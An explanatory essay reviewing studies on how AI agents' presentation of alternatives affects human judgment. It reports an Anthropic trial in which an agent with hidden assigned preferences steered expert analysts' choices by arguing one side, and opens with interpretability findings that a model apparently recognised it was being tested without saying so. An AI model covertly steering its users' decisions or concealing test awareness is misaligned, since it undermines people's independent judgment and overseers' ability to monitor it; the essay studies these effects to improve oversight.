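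The researchers, most of them at Anthropic, used the tool to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. They found cases in which the model had apparently recognised that it was being tested without saying so. If such a tool worked well on agents, someone could check whether the agent was considering the delay or the old email about gift cards when it rejected the patch.

The need for an outside check is growing. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning less useful for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's. If models do more of their reasoning without writing it out, their written reasoning will contain fewer of the influences that a report omits.

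Fraser-Taliente and colleagues note that these tools' training does not explicitly reward faithful descriptions, so a description can also sound right and be wrong. They checked their main findings with independent methods. Even a correct description would show only that the agent had represented the delay. Showing that the delay caused the choice would take a further experiment, such as changing the activations and seeing whether the choice changes. Lindsey writes that the concern about written reasoning makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitoring tools that read activations, which suggests that the tools still need work.

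Companies that sell access to their strongest models generally keep the models' internals private, so the web shop's manager can't use tools that read activations on those models. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues have released versions of their tool for popular open models. With any other agent, the manager can still change a fact in the task and run it again.

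## Do readers judge better when they see the alternatives?

Rerunning a task to test an agent's reasons takes patience, and most managers will read the deliverable once and then decide. A list of alternatives might improve that decision even if the agent wrote the list after choosing, or it might only add reading time. Two experiments from the autumn of 2026 provide relevant evidence. Anthropic measured how far analysts follow an agent that argues for only one option, and a team mostly from the University of Washington measured what changes when people see the results of several analyses instead of one.

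### An agent with a hidden preference

Herdağdelen and colleagues, who ran the Anthropic trial, gave 50 people with experience in causal analysis a realistic job. A fictional farming cooperative offers its members a paid advisory service, and the board has to decide whether to expand the service or end it. Expansion makes sense if the service raises productivity by about 3% to 4%. But the board had not said what it meant by productivity, and each analyst had to make four decisions before estimating the effect:

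| Decision | One option | The other option | Analysts who chose the agent's option |
|---|---|---|---|
| What to measure | Yield per hectare | Yield per unit of operating cost | 92% |
| How to weight the farms | All farms equally | Larger producers more heavily | 90% |
| How to compare the farms | Changes before and after enrolment | A direct comparison with statistical adjustments | 82% |
| Which farms to cover | Only those enrolled | All members | 81% |

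The percentages come from 凤凰网's *现实版“思想钢印”！Anthropic惊悚实验曝光，86%顶尖专家关键决策被AI控制* (2026), a sensational Chinese article that reproduces many of the trial's detailed figures. Both options in each row are defensible, and each choice could move the estimate by several percentage points, enough to push it across the board's threshold.

The analysts worked with Claude Code, running on Claude Opus 4.8. They didn't know that a coin flip had decided which option their agent would favour on each decision. The agent had hidden instructions to raise that option and make the best honest case for it. It was not allowed to lie, invent data or hide unfavourable results, but it could change its mind if the data clearly contradicted that option.

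The analysts agreed with the agent on 86% of the decisions, compared with about half if the agent had no influence. So, on average, 86% of analysts chose an option when the agent argued for it and 14% chose the same option when the agent argued against it, a difference of 72 percentage points. Wright (2026), in *Expert Judgement Can Be Easily Hacked by AI, Anthropic Study Finds*, correctly reports the 86% as a share of decisions in the text, but the article's subheading incorrectly gives it as a share of participants.

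The agent also had a random preference about the final recommendation, but its direct influence there was weaker. When it favoured expansion, 54% of the analysts recommended expansion, compared with 36% when it opposed expansion, a difference that was not statistically significant. But the four earlier decisions had already largely determined the recommendation. In an exploratory analysis, the agent's random preferences on those decisions correctly predicted 82% of the recommendations to expand or end the service, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common recommendation.

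Forming an opinion beforehand only partly kept the analysts from deferring to the agent. In 38 cases, an analyst stated a preference before the agent gave its own. The analyst switched 60% of the time when the agent disagreed and 6% of the time when it agreed. One analyst spent more than 40 minutes reading the background material and writing a plan. The agent argued against two of the plan's choices, and the analyst replied, "Okay, let use you recomendation."

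### What the analysts heard and what they asked

The agent seldom explained why a competent analyst might choose the other option. According to *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), an article on the German AI news site KIberblick, the researchers traced the agent's influence to "making the case for only one option". On 77% of the decisions, the agent also gave its view before the analyst had taken a position, when many analysts probably had no opinion yet.

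The analysts didn't often make up for this by asking about alternatives. On 39% of the decisions, they neither asked nor took a side. This is a good reason to include the alternatives in the deliverable by default, since a reader who has to request them may never do so.

After the task, the analysts filled out a questionnaire about why they had chosen each option over the other, without being able to look back at the conversation. 77% repeated arguments the agent had given them, sometimes almost word for word, and only 15% mentioned the agent. Wright describes them as dressing up Claude's analysis as their own. That seems harsh, because the questionnaire asked for reasons, and someone persuaded by a good argument will naturally repeat it. Most also remembered correctly which options they had chosen.

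Still, the answers would mislead a colleague who used them to judge how independent the analysis was. About half the analysts (52%) rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. Those who had followed the agent on all four decisions were about as confident in their recommendation as the rest, averaging 71 out of 100 compared with 73. Six people guessed that the study was about AI's influence on human decisions, but nobody suspected the coin flips.

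Nobody made a mistake by following the agent, because both options were defensible. The agent may well have prevented mistakes. Another 11 people chose to do the task without AI, and six of them made errors that invalidated their results, compared with three of the 50 who used the agent. The 11 also took longer, with a median of 90 minutes against 65. Because people chose whether to use AI, the two groups may have differed in other ways that affected their performance, but the comparison gives managers who distrust agents no reason to assume that working without one is safer.

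Questions that should have been decided by the cooperative's priorities were decided by a coin flip. A board that worries about costs needs a different measure from a board that is short of land. Agents also have preferences when no one assigns them by coin flip. When the researchers ran the agent without assigned preferences, it chose the same five options in 91% of runs. Many organisations that use the same agent could therefore end up with the same choices, and readers might mistake this for independent agreement.

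The trial has several limits. The researchers told the agent to argue for one side, and an ordinary agent might do so less persistently. The trial used one task with synthetic data, and the analysts knew the methods but not farming. Nearly a third had at most two years of analysis experience. The researchers publicly registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 people had started.

Most importantly for lists of alternatives, the trial did not test showing both sides. Every agent argued for one side, and no group of analysts received an equally good case for each option. The researchers suggest that agents could make the best argument for every option or ask for the user's opinion before giving their own. Turner's standing instruction, which requires the agent to explain why a competent analyst might choose differently, has a similar aim. These proposals are sensible and the trial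 gives a reason to try them, but it provides no evidence that they work.

A follow-up could test the effect of showing alternatives by giving some agents the same random preferences and requiring them to argue for the other option as well. If agreement fell from 86% to 70%, the agent's preference would shift choices by 40 points instead of 72. Less agreement wouldn't necessarily mean better judgment, because people could disagree with an agent at random. To check for this, the follow-up could tell half the analysts that the board cares mostly about costs. If seeing both sides improves judgment, those analysts should choose the cost-based measure more often, whichever option the agent was assigned to prefer.

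### Showing several results

In their experiment for *Agentic Path Maps*, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues showed people the alternatives. The 48 participants, recruited mostly through the researchers' university, had some statistical training but not enough to design a set of alternative analyses themselves. They considered whether having children affects how often people have extramarital affairs, and whether the size of a group of capuchin monkeys affects its chance of winning a fight.

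For each question, participants first marked the answer they thought most likely and the range of answers they found plausible. They then reviewed analyses that the researchers described as AI-generated, and marked their answers again after the analyses were hidden. Each person saw a single analysis for one question and several for the other. The single analysis came with its result, main choices, the reasons for those choices, and code. When there were several, participants also saw a grid with a column for each analysis and a row for each choice, so they could tell which choices had produced which result.

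The alternatives came from a multiverse analysis. The researchers picked questions on which nine reasonable analyses disagreed even about the direction of the effect. People who saw a single analysis always saw the one with the lowest or highest result. People who saw several saw either all nine or only those with the lowest, middle and highest results.

The researchers measured how strongly an extreme result influenced people by dividing the change in a person's estimate by the distance between the original estimate and the result. Suppose the web shop's manager guesses that the update reduced orders by 10%, then reads the agent's figure of 18%. If the manager changes the guess to 16%, it has moved six of the eight points, so the result has a weight of 0.75. For people who saw several results, the researchers used the result that the person's estimate had moved towards.

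Seeing several analyses reduced the weight people gave the extreme result by 0.28 on average. For the manager in the example, the weight would drop to 0.47, and the new estimate would be a little under 14% instead of 16%. The standardised effect was −0.63, with a plausible range from −0.99 to −0.24. The researchers classed any effect beyond 0.4 in either direction as very large. People's final estimates were also closer to the middle of the nine results, an effect of −0.38.

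Readers' certainty hardly changed. The range of answers they found plausible was very slightly wider after seeing several analyses than after seeing one, and the difference could easily be due to chance. This is the most disappointing result, because everyone who saw several analyses had just learned that reasonable methods disagreed about the direction of the effect. When describing how they had made sense of the results, seven people mentioned becoming less certain. But others looked for the one correct analysis, and one person picked the analysis closest to what they already believed. A reader who does that can find support for any opinion that appears in a list of alternatives.

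The benefits took time and effort:

| Measure | Average change when people saw several analyses |
|---|---|
| Time spent reviewing | 138 seconds longer |
| Difficulty of the task, on a scale from 1 to 9 | 0.67 higher |
| Difficulty of following the presentation, same scale | 0.41 higher |
| Useful effort spent on understanding, same scale | 0.18 higher |

The last figure is uncertain enough that the true change could be zero. Most participants thought the effort was worthwhile, and two-thirds preferred the display with several analyses. One felt they had done more work with that display instead of taking the AI's word that there was only one way to do the analysis.

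Showing readers nine analyses was not clearly better than showing them three. Those who saw nine gave the extreme result 0.08 less weight, spent 26 seconds longer reading, and reported slightly less useful effort than those who saw three. Only 24 people saw each version, and all these differences could be due to chance. The researchers reasonably describe the sample of three as a promising middle ground.

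But an agent can choose the lowest, middle and highest results only if it has all nine. If the web shop's agent runs three analyses and shows all three, it may have missed both extremes. If it runs twelve and picks three that agree, the manager will be more confident than before. An agent that reports a sample should therefore state how many analyses it ran and how it picked the ones it shows.

### Two reasons the benefit may be smaller in practice

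The experiment's comparison favoured showing alternatives, because the single result was always extreme. An agent that picked one of the nine analyses at random would produce the lowest or highest result only two times in nine. If it produced the middle one, someone who followed it would already be near the middle, and seeing the other results would make little difference. The researchers chose extreme results deliberately, to test whether a single result would sway people at all. The −0.63 therefore measures how well alternatives protect a reader from an unlucky or slanted result. The average benefit across ordinary deliverables is probably smaller.

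The alternatives were also better than those a typical agent would supply. Human experts had designed the analyses for an earlier benchmark, and the researchers checked the code by hand. An agent's own list may leave out the analysis that would have changed the reader's mind. In Gao and Xiao's experiment on stock-market data, all 150 agents overlooked an approach that most human teams had used. The experts' analyses also came with computed results, whereas an agent's list often contains only an option and a reason for rejecting it. Without a result, a note that the agent had also considered revenue would not have moved anyone's estimate towards the middle.

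None of the nine results was the correct answer, so the researchers treated the middle as the sensible conclusion. That is fair only if the analyses are equally good. The researchers also departed from their registered plan by excluding some extreme values of their main measure, and they report that some participants found marking their beliefs confusing.

The experiment also did not test the most attractive use of alternatives, which is to let readers apply what they personally know. In the aquarium example, the teacher knows that some of the children live outside the state and could have used that knowledge if given a list of prices by residence. In the experiment, hardly anyone would have had personal knowledge relevant to fights between capuchin monkeys. Nobody seems to have tested whether a manager who sees a rejected patch will remember the gift-card promotion and object in time. This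 seems likely because the manager could easily connect the two, but it is still a guess.

### Asking readers to imagine the alternative

Asking readers about alternatives is another way to draw attention to them. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) had 214 people do writing tasks with AI help, such as one based on a long set of product reviews. For each task, the AI produced a plan and a draft. Before reading the draft, some participants had to identify the plan's unstated assumptions, some had to answer a what-if question about how the outcome would change if a key step were different, some had to do both, and a comparison group did neither. Participants then judged whether the AI's work was ready to use.

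The researchers looked for overreliance, which means accepting an AI's output when one's own knowledge or the evidence gives reason not to. The questions about assumptions reduced it most, without adding to people's mental load. The what-if questions did worse, though participants thought they were more helpful. The researchers warn that combining the two kinds may be ineffective or even harmful.

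The weaker result for what-if questions doesn't necessarily count against showing alternatives, even though such questions are about alternatives. People who see several analyses learn how the result changes, while people who answer a what-if question have to imagine it. If someone asks the web shop's manager how the conclusion would differ had the agent adjusted for last year's dip, the manager can only guess without the calculation, and may feel that the guess counts as a check. An assumption is easier to work with. A manager who notices that the plan takes the order records to be complete knows to call the warehouse. This difference would reconcile the two studies, but the experiment doesn't establish that it is why the assumptions questions worked better. The tasks also differed, since one was about writing and the other about numbers.

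Many rejected alternatives can also be written as assumptions. "I assumed that all the children live in the state" is shorter than a second price calculation, and the teacher can correct it immediately. But participants in the experiment had to find the assumptions themselves, and that work may be why they were careful. An agent that lists its own assumptions does this work for the reader.

The participants' preference for what-if questions suggests that surveys of what people like can be a poor guide to what helps them judge well. According to Ghosh and colleagues, earlier research by Buçinca and others on making people think before they accept an AI's advice also found that the methods that reduced overreliance most were often the ones people found frustrating or cumbersome. So an employer can infer little about whether people judged better from the fact that two-thirds of them preferred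 seeing several analyses, and complaints about a format wouldn't prove that it had failed.

An explanation can even make readers less careful. Ghosh and colleagues describe research in which people took the presence of an explanation as a sign that the AI was competent, and so checked its answer less closely. A tidy list of rejected options might have the same effect. But the same review reports that explanations comparing the AI's choice with a plausible alternative have reduced overreliance and sometimes helped people learn. An example of such an explanation is "I chose to undo the update because it takes an hour and a patch takes three to five days."

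### Evidence without a recommendation

Tim Miller, a computer scientist who studies how AI systems should explain themselves, went further in 2023 and argued that decision aids should stop leading with a recommendation. When a system recommends first, its explanation mostly defends the recommendation, and the user can do little except accept or ignore it. Miller's alternative, "evaluative AI", presents the evidence for and against each option the user is considering and recommends none of them. For the web shop's diagnosis, before anyone has called the warehouse, this might look like:

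> If the update broke the checkout, the drop should start with the release, and it did, within an hour. But customers would normally complain, and none have. If the new checkout leaves orders out of the records, the drop should also start with the release, and customers would have nothing to complain about. The warehouse would also still be sending as many parcels as before, which I have not been able to check. If the dip is seasonal, orders should have fallen in the same two weeks last year, and they did, by 4%. But a seasonal dip would be unlikely to start within an hour of a release.

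This is close to Heuer's matrix without the totals. The manager has to compare the explanations and will probably notice that a call to the warehouse would distinguish between the first two.

Thao Le, Miller and others tested the idea in experiments published in 2024, in which people judged house prices with help from AI. One version of the system gave a recommendation with an explanation, another gave only an explanation, and the evaluative version gave evidence for and against each possible answer. The evaluative version calculated the strength of the evidence by comparing how probable each fact would be if an answer were true and if it were false, much like the calculation behind the 18-to-1 ratio for the timing of the web shop's drop.

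People made more accurate decisions with the evaluative version than with either of the others, and they relied on the AI less. However, under-reliance (rejecting the AI's view when it was right) was slightly higher than with the version that made recommendations. Because the houses had known prices, the experiments could measure accuracy, which the farming trial and the experiment with several analyses could not. These experiments are therefore the best evidence that seeing both sides can lead to better decisions. But someone judging a house price has a short list of possible answers and a handful of facts, whereas an agent's report may depend on dozens of choices, most of which the reader may never have thought about.

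An agent also can't leave every choice to the reader. It has to choose something to measure to estimate the effect of the farm service, and stopping to present neutral evidence on each of the four decisions would defeat much of the purpose of delegating. Presenting neutral evidence fits best at the end, or at the one or two decisions that could change the outcome. Some readers also want a recommendation. One participant who saw several analyses asked for the AI's preferred choice to be marked, partly to be able to disagree with it.

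The agent could give the evidence on each option before its recommendation. The order may matter, because the agent in the farming trial often spoke before the analyst had formed an opinion. KIberblick recommends writing down one's own inclination before typing the request, which is simpler and doesn't depend on the agent. People can then compare that note with their final choice, although many would probably abandon what they wrote, since 60% switched when the agent disagreed.

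### The reader's time

An extra 138 seconds is trivial for a decision about the shop's checkout. But a manager who receives 20 deliverables a day would spend an extra 46 minutes a day, and would probably soon start skipping the alternatives. The people in the experiment were less likely to skip them because they joined a one-hour video session, received a $50 gift card and reviewed only one analysis or set of analyses at a time.

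In a 2026 auditing study, people submitted 150 of 160 AI-drafted reports (94%) without editing them. Some may have read the reports carefully and agreed with them, but the result does suggest that a list of alternatives at the end of a finished draft may come too late, when the easiest thing to do is approve it.

Readers might pay more attention to the list of alternatives while the agent is still working. Pu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave*, interviewed 12 people who use agents every day. Ten said they often watched the agent work to catch mistakes, but mostly found its log impossible to follow and felt they were wasting their time. The researchers then built Sidecar, a panel beside the agent's chat that picks out decisions the agent has made without being asked and suggests other directions.

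Sixteen people used an agent with and without the panel to build a web application and generate a video. With the panel, they felt more involved in the agent's work and considered alternatives they would not have thought of. They also noticed decisions they had forgotten to specify and would otherwise have discovered only in the finished product. These findings are mostly self-reported, and the study compared the panel with no panel, so they don't show that the finished work was better.

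The panel takes up less of people's time here because they are waiting anyway, but participants still reported a higher mental workload with it. They welcomed the extra thinking about their own problem but minded having to work out how a suggestion related to what the agent was doing, especially when it concerned something several steps ahead. While the agent works, the web shop's manager could use a message like "I am about to undo the update, which removes gift cards", but not a suggestion about next year's checkout.

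Telling the manager early also makes it easier to change course. But when an agent works overnight, nobody is watching its panel, so the manager won't see the alternatives until the report.

### When the reader is another AI

Companies increasingly use one AI system to check another's work, and text that would take a person two extra minutes to read is little burden for an AI. But AI judges may give too much credit for structure. They have preferred structured analyses when human experts, judging blind, were split. An agent that learns to satisfy such a judge could produce neater lists of alternatives without considering any of them more carefully.

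AI judges sometimes agree with experts. *InsightPro* (2026) had three experts score 72 research ideas without knowing which system had produced each one, then compared their scores with GPT-6 Astra's. Averaged over six criteria, the model's scores correlated at 0.59 with the experts' scores, while the experts' scores correlated at 0.57 with one another. By that measure, the model could stand in for an expert as well as another expert could.

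Soundness was the only criterion on which GPT-6 Astra matched the experts less well than they matched one another. The experts also found it the hardest criterion to agree on, and every AI judge had trouble with it. Yet soundness is what a reviewer of rejected alternatives most needs to judge. The researchers removed the names of the systems but did not rewrite the ideas into a common format, so the comparison can't rule out that both the model and the experts favoured ideas with a clear layout.

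A company can check its own AI reviewer for this bias by submitting the web shop's report twice, once as it stands and once with a note that the agent rejected both rebuilding the checkout from scratch and closing the shop. The note adds nothing useful, so if the second version regularly scores higher, the reviewer is rewarding reports just for listing rejected alternatives.

AI reviewers are better suited to the checks that people skip, such as reading the agent's full trace, which Bertran and colleagues' auditor did. But if the agent has recorded "gift cards unavailable" as acceptable, a reviewer with the same files will have no reason to object, because only the manager knows that the promotion starts in the morning.
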